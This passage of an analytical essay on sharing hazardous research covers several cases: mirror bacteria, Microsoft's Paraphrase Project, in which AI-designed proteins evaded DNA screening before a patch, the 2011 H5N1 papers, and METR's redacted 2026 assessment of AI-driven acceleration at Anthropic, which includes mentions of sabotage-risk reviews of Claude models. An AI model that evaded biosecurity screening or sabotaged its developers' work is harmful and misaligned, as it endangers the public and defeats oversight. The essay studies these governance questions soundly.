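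Experiments may not settle the matter soon. Some critics think it would help to test how the immune system responds to individual mirror molecules. Smith agrees that scientists would learn something from such tests, but mirror bacteria are a whole class of possible organisms, and a reassuring result for one molecule or species would not show that the others are safe.

Alexander Titus, who serves on a US national commission on biotechnology, objects that a hypothetical doomsday distracts from measurable biological threats. Zadeh also notes that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, takes a strong interest in unlikely disasters that could end humanity's future. It paid for Esvelt's early research and supported the technical report, so a critic may fairly ask whether that interest influenced the conclusions. But funding hardly explains the agreement of people like Adamala, who gave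 up a project she loved. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, synthetic biologists from the group describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who rarely call for a ban.

### Whether the critics could have come in earlier

Neither Ting Zhu nor Ellington is among the 38 authors (the Zhu on the list is Xinguang Zhu, a plant scientist). The published accounts don't mention whether the group consulted either of them before publishing.

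Caution made some sense in 2022, when Relman and Esvelt didn't yet know how bad the danger was or whether they would ever publish. A careless critic might have spread something that should have stayed private. By the autumn of 2024 the group had decided to release everything within weeks, so a leak would mostly have made it public a little sooner.

Planned publication lowers the bar in the rough test for admitting a critic in biosecurity. On the test's original figures, a correction had to be worth more than a sixth of the harm of a leak. If planned publication cuts that harm to a hundredth, a correction needs to be worth only a sixtieth of the original harm, even if the critic is now ten times as likely to talk. Zhu and Ellington were also experts in making unusual biological molecules and organisms, so they had little to learn from the group about how to do it.

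Smith remembers a different worry, that readers would dismiss the whole thing as science fiction. The group waited nervously when the article appeared. A hostile critic who spoke first might have persuaded readers to dismiss it. This is an understandable reason to keep critics out, but a group with a bad argument would have the same reason, so it deserves less weight than the danger of the information itself.

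The group could have sent its critics the manuscript a few weeks ahead, under the same embargo as the security committee, and published their replies beside the article. Readers would then have seen specialists set out the dispute over food and competition in full on the first day. The main recommendation would probably have survived. The article already proposed no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research and medicine, which was a large part of what Zhu wanted. Not everyone the group admitted favoured strict limits. Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah who develops drugs from mirror molecules, signed the article and still thinks red lines are too blunt.

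## The Paraphrase Project: an outside committee decides who sees what

In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the suppliers patched it. The Microsoft-led team called this work the Paraphrase Project. The team published most of what it knew in *Science* in October 2025, but held back some of the data and code and left a nonprofit to decide who could see them. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, by contrast, released their whole argument at once. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that, as far as he knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

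### Telling the people who could fix it

Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer on his staff, began looking into the problem while Horvitz was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They needed the suppliers' help to test it, so more people learned of it almost at once. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they went to the top executives of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, puts the number of companies at four.

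At the workshop, in October 2023, Horvitz met Greg McKelvey, whom The Tech describes as the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council at the time. McKelvey had the paper in his hand and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this". On a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalls that a biosecurity official at a different White House office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a weakness that defenders don't yet know about. That official may have been McKelvey. The team showed the paper quietly to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. At least McKelvey already had a copy when he gave his advice, so Horvitz had made his first access decisions without that advice.

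Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, asked early on whom the group could safely tell. The group reasoned that it could include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because they were already close enough to the problem. Beal said "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

This rule is good for deciding how much detail to give someone who already has the idea, but worse for deciding whom to tell in the first place, because a person may be able to do something without having thought of it. The tools were free to download, so the idea may have been the hardest thing to obtain. In practice the team seems to have used a stricter test and admitted people who could help with the repair. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists twelve contributors from eight organisations, including the two suppliers, three makers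 of screening software and a British university. One contributor was Tessa Alexanian, who had co-written the guidance for newcomers to biosecurity. She is now technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from biology.

The group met regularly and worked discreetly for ten months, according to Horvitz in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Around July 2024 it told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, about the weakness and the fix. James Diggans, who set up Twist's biosecurity programme, says the members were grateful and excited, but he is not a neutral source because he chairs the consortium and worked on the project.

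The order in which people heard mattered more than the number. Conjecture's leak formula gives twelve people who are each 98% reliable about a 22% chance of at least one leak. Telling one person at each of 40 more companies raises the chance to about 65%, but the repair was ready by the time those companies heard, so a leak then would have done much less harm.

Jeff Kaufman had argued that biosecurity can't copy computer security because nobody can update the human body. This weakness was in software, so the team could copy computer security almost exactly. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security executives and borrowed their emergency procedure for newly discovered flaws. When a group has a misuse idea, usually nobody can fix the problem in ten months, so the group has no obvious people to tell first.

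### Why deciding what to publish took so long

Wittmann told Microsoft Research that the suppliers' main screening systems had a patch within a week or two, and that the team wrote the paper within a month and extended the study within two months. The team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. The whole project lasted about two years, so these decisions must have overlapped with the later repair work, when the team was checking whether the patch worked beyond the original case.

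The team spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some advisers wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce the results and build better defences, while others wanted the team to hold back. Diggans described the review at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He thought each reviewer's opinion mostly reflected their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers also tended to have outsized influence, because authors remove information until every reviewer is satisfied.

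One objection was therefore enough to remove a detail, much as one veto could keep a Conjecture project secret. An experiment might have settled some of the disagreements, but it would have required making the proteins and testing whether they would be good weapons. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would be toxic.

Another speaker at the workshop, Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale, said that the experts his company consulted about releasing a model had agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. The comparison with the Paraphrase Project is loose, because EvolutionaryScale was judging different material and wanted to release a product. The instruction is easy to try, though it could make reviewers overlook a danger that is still some years away.

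In December 2024 the team released a cautious preprint. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first version submitted because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. This did not surprise Horvitz, who was trying to prevent bad actors from reproducing it. He says on the podcast that the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld.

The reviewers had a good reason to ask for the data, because some authors make or sell screening software and were reporting that this software now worked. Without the data, readers could not have checked that claim.

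The final paper contains much more than the preprint. Alexanian explains that the authors asked what someone could do with each piece of information, and whether publishing it would let that person do anything they couldn't already do with free tools. This comparison let them release material that had looked dangerous in isolation. In January 2025, some readers told her that even the preprint was more convincing than other papers on AI and biosecurity because it had data. David Thorstad had been asking for that kind of evidence about other threats, but insiders refused to give him the details.

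### What a requester must show

A researcher who wants the withheld material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves, the researcher must sign a data usage agreement written for that case, which includes a promise not to disclose the material, before receiving it.

The Paraphrase Project sorted its material into three tiers by how much each would help someone who wanted to do harm. Alexanian thought the AI-generated designs alone might help such a person a bit, and that the designs together with a record of which ones the screening had caught would help quite a bit more. The third tier is the software, which would save an attacker from assembling the whole process, but which other researchers need to reproduce the study or build stronger screening.

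All three tiers contain data or code. The idea that AI tools could defeat the screening is in the paper itself, so no committee can now restrict it. Tiered access suited this project because the idea had become fairly safe to publish once the suppliers had their patch. The same approach would do little for a group whose dangerous idea can be stated in one sentence.

Horvitz writes that the review ensures that only legitimate scientists doing relevant research gain access. Alexanian describes the standard a little differently. She says the designers treated admission as a question "not of what gets you in but what gets you out", and that most people with a reason for wanting the data should be able to get it. The designers based this approach partly on how DNA suppliers check their customers. Someone without a recognisable institution can apply with a good explanation of why they don't have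 one.

The difference matters for outsiders, such as a philosopher who wants to check whether the authors have exaggerated. That is a purpose, but a strict reviewer might not call it relevant research. Alexanian's version is better for critics and independent researchers, as long as the committee follows it. Neither version does much against a malicious insider like Bruce Ivins, who had an identity, an affiliation and a legitimate use for anthrax.

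IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake. This is a clear improvement on Conjecture's procedure, under which a rejected candidate might never learn that anyone had considered her. But the reply goes to IBBIS, which made the decision.

The committee is also less independent than it first appears. Alexanian, who helped design the scheme, is an author of the paper and works for IBBIS, and Microsoft pays for the scheme. None of this suggests that anyone would unfairly refuse a critic access. The arrangement is still much better than letting the paper's authors choose their own critics, and IBBIS could improve it by sending disputed refusals to someone with no link to the paper.

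The usage agreement could also prevent critics from stating their conclusions publicly. If an approved researcher finds that the patched software still misses something, the suppliers need to hear the details first, but she needs to be free to say so in public, even if she can't show the evidence. A critic's agreement should therefore apply to the material but not to her conclusions.

### Money, and how the arrangement ends

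Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to store the material and run the scheme in perpetuity. Horvitz modelled it on Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which has an endowment meant to last as long as the university does. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. Conjecture's published rules also named successors, but they relied on individuals rather than on money set aside for the job.

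The scheme also provides for declassification, the general release of the material once the risk has fallen. MIRI's 2018 policy had no such provision. Horvitz mentions no date or test for declassification, though, and a committee with permanent funding has no pressing reason to start the process. A review every two years would help. Diggans pointed out that the AI tools used in the study were already two years old when the paper appeared, so parts of the withheld material may soon add little to what anyone can do with newer tools.

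The risk of a leak also grows as more people are approved. If IBBIS approved ten people a year, each with a 2% chance of leaking, it would have approved 100 after a decade, and the chance that at least one of them had leaked would be about 87%. If only ten of the 100 had received the software, the chance that at least one of those ten had leaked it would be about 18%. A permanent scheme can therefore delay the spread of its less sensitive material but probably can't prevent it. Relying on delay is acceptable for data that might make an attacker's life "a bit easier", but it would be reckless for anything that could start a pandemic.

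### The missing record

More than a year after the paper came out, there are no published figures on how many people have asked for access, how many IBBIS has approved or refused, or how long a decision takes. No one has publicly complained of being unfairly excluded.

The silence could mean that the scheme works smoothly or that hardly anyone has used it. Some researchers may have found enough in the published paper, and others may have looked at the form and given up. Neither group would appear in a count of refusals. Alexanian said she hoped that a number of people would get access and that those who tried and failed would explain why.

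IBBIS could publish useful figures without revealing anything dangerous, including the number of requests, approvals and refusals for each tier, the typical wait, and how many refusals it reversed after a reply. It could also report how many applicants had no institutional affiliation and what happened to their requests. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, raised the question of fairness at the National Academies workshop and suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design access rules. A breakdown by country would show whether those scientists are getting access.

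### Why the same idea failed for bird flu

Scientists had tried something similar in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had studied how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread between mammals and sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the dispute over the papers became public that December. NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods. The government said it would find a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

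In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that the papers should eventually appear in full, partly because nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the redacted parts. At the end of March NSABB considered revised versions and dropped its objection, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by late June. In a special issue on the affair, *Science* reported that there was still no comprehensive international system for handling such research and giving access to those who needed it, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Science* (2012).

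One problem was that nobody was responsible for choosing the readers. The journals could store a file but could not vet the people who asked for it. If the US government chose, other countries would object. Both teams had worked with viruses that originated in Southeast Asia, where H5N1 had killed people. Laboratories there had a strong claim to see the results, which might help them watch for a dangerous strain.

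The law also made it difficult to share papers selectively. Export controls generally don't cover published science, but they can apply to a paper that its authors send only to selected foreigners. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before he submitted his revised manuscript. Freedom-of-information law made it hard for an American agency to hold unclassified papers and refuse most requests to read them.

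The organisers would also have needed to agree on a custodian, a list of readers and a legal basis within a few months. The papers were already written, Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in September 2011, and health officials wanted the details.

These difficulties were smaller or absent for the Paraphrase team, which wanted the restriction and could spend more than a year designing it. A company paid, a nonprofit agreed to hold the material, and relatively few people needed to see it. Most importantly, the suppliers had installed their repair, so a wrong decision about one reader would do far less harm than with a flu virus. The committee's success in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a similar one could have handled the H5N1 papers.

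People have since proposed using tiered access more widely. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, recommends that governments and funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and reassess the restrictions regularly. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives guidance on ranking the tools by risk, deciding which users are legitimate and verifying who they are. With standards like these in place, people disputing the next paper might not have to argue first about who counts as a suitable reader.

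### What a group of ten could copy

Much of the scheme is just good habits written down. The table separates the parts that a group of ten could manage itself from those that depend on a larger organization.

| Part of the scheme | What ten people could do alone |
|---|---|
| Sorting material by what it adds to free tools | All of it |
| Asking for identity, affiliation and purpose | All of it, though they can check less |
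| Giving reasons for a refusal and inviting a reply | All of it |
| A signed usage agreement | Write one, but struggle to enforce it |
| Reviewers with no stake in the work | Borrow two or three from other groups |
| Access that outlasts the group | Very little without a lasting custodian |
| Warning everyone who must make a repair | Very little without an existing network |

The comparison with free tools is the part most worth copying. It makes people explain what they fear about each item, and it would have helped Beren Millidge's colleagues, whose alarming secret ideas had already been published.

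Borrowed reviewers cost little at first but are hard to keep. Suppose, with invented figures, that each request takes ten hours of skilled work at $100 an hour and 20 requests arrive each year. Reviewing would then cost $20,000 a year, and an endowment that pays out 4% annually would need $500,000 to cover it. Horvitz doesn't give the size of Microsoft's endowment. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that managed access will cost a lot of money, that independent academics and small startups don't have it, and that governments should help pay. A group of ten would do better to ask an existing custodian to hold its material. Alexanian says IBBIS is already discussing similar arrangements with others who have sensitive work on AI and biology. A group with an idea that advances AI capabilities would need a different kind of custodian.

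The network is even harder to build. Horvitz could reach the chief executives of DNA suppliers because he was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and an email from an unknown group might have gone unread. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes a consortium that may now be changing this. It maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences and has already coordinated responses to several possible weaknesses. The same weakness tends to affect many screening tools, so a finder who tells only one maker leaves the others exposed. The consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements for such disclosures and is setting up a permanent working group, which would give a small team somewhere to take its discovery before showing it to anyone else.

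## An outside critic inside Anthropic: METR's 2026 assessment

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, let an outside nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) study a large amount of secret material, then controlled how much of it METR could share. METR, based in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models. It wanted to know how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the development of new ones, because a large speed-up could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly.

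Much of the evidence on this question probably contains ideas that could advance capabilities, since whatever makes Anthropic faster might also make its competitors faster. METR saw a great deal that its readers did not. David Thorstad, who doubted the biological threats that worried effective altruists, never got to see the details of those threats.

### Who saw what, and on what terms

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

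Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR never asked to try these models and worked from records and interviews. METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic gave METR codenames for the unreleased models, such as "Model 3", that differ from the ones its staff use, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This easy precaution is presumably meant to make a leaked document harder to interpret.

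METR has stricter secrecy rules than most small groups. In a post about them, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background and reference checks, and a log of slips and near misses. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interrogations. According to the rules, even confirming that METR lacks access to something can give information away. A group of ten could copy most of these measures, though doing so would not remove every risk. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, but METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

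METR controlled its methods and conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information.

While the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with better terms. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto what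 this team publishes, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the assessment of acceleration had begun well before this arrangement and was separate from it. The November report therefore came out under the broader right to redact. The narrower right might not have changed much, because Anthropic could still have defined a category that covered how it trains its models.

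### What METR found

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is a score that combines many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or its models were less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' were.

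METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

Access affected these estimates. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and no other change of pace. The internal models make that much harder to believe.

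He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. The team changed its mind after seeing the evidence, which gives readers some reassurance. But METR exists partly to look for dangers of this kind, so it is not a hostile critic.

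### The two versions of the August report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR uses a slightly different measure, comparing Anthropic's present progress with its past progress.

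The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

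KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's public statement that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That statement was true if the estimate was 1.97, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the problem.

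The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read the November report and thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

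### What readers can't check

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says its report therefore does not achieve what it calls transparency on evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

This matters more because much of the hidden evidence, according to METR, had several sensible readings. METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. A second group of experts might have weighed it differently.

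METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outside experts therefore can't check one of the judgments where METR most needed a second opinion.

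Readers can see some much weaker evidence from informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and the experiment may fail anyway.

Readers also have to consider how independent METR is. It runs on donations and had recently secured commitments of about $71 million, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But it needs companies to keep giving it access, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. It still publicly criticised Anthropic's August report, in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

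Anthropic compares its use of outside evaluators to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank doesn't choose its regulator and can't decide what the regulator may look at.

### One redaction, two motives

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be safety, since faster progress elsewhere might increase the danger METR was studying, or it could equally be commercial, since the other developers are Anthropic's competitors.

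McCandlish gave both reasons in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right tradeoff. McCandlish co-founded Anthropic, leads much of its safety work and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, is its responsible scaling officer, so he has good reason to care about both the danger and the company's secrets.

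The safety argument is serious. If a training method really doubled a company's rate of progress, almost everyone who worries about dangerous ideas would consider publishing it reckless. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and it would have been odd to publish a method for faster progress two months later.

But a company would want to keep such a method secret even if it thought the safety argument was nonsense, so outsiders can infer very little about its motive from the redaction. For a method like this, the motive hardly matters, because the redaction is justified on safety grounds regardless. The cases that matter are those where only the commercial reason applies, such as when a company wants to hide a failed project, a staffing problem or an internal forecast that contradicts its public statements. Releasing those facts might hurt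 the company without helping anyone build a more powerful model.

There is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its power this way. The private version of the August report was non-public information, so Anthropic could have stopped METR from quoting the report's embarrassing sentence about exceeding a factor of two, but it allowed the quotation. This is one example, and readers can't know whether Anthropic removed other quotations.

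### Checking the redactions

One way to separate the two motives is to have a second reviewer read the redacted passages and ask whether the safety reason alone would justify each redaction. METR did something like this for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and judged the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted text when it reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

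METR has not always done this. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. The question hardly arose in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

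The November redactions were to METR's own report, so METR, the usual second reviewer, was now the author. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions, but Brinsa notes that METR did not endorse that reason. Neither METR nor Anthropic has announced that anyone else checked the redactions.

A second reviewer would be one more person who could leak or use the material, but would not need to read all of it. Suppose Anthropic made 40 redactions and ten of them had only a commercial justification. A reviewer who read eight chosen at random would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of those ten. Anthropic should not choose the reviewer or the sample, and a government body that builds no AI models might be a better choice than another nonprofit that depends on companies for access.

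METR could also do part of the job just by saying how many of the redactions it thought the safety reason justified. This would add no risk, since METR has already seen the evidence. The October arrangement explicitly allows METR to make such judgments, so its next reports may include them.

The other remedy is a public statement of what the company removed and why, and here METR and Anthropic did more. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that this table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

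The reasons for the redactions are much less detailed than the table. Anthropic explained the redactions in general terms, and McCandlish added the commercial reason in his own post, but neither said which redactions were made for safety. Labelling every redaction might create an attention hazard, and METR found that it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what they hid. But Anthropic could publish the number of redactions made for each reason, which would reveal almost nothing, and METR could say whether it agreed with the count.

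Anthropic could also set a date for reconsidering the redactions. The safety reason for withholding evidence gets weaker as other developers discover the same methods, so evidence from October 2026 may be harmless to release within a year or two. If Anthropic still refused to release it then, that would suggest a commercial motive more strongly than anything available now. McCandlish said the company was still weighing the pros and cons of its decision, but he did not say when it would decide again.
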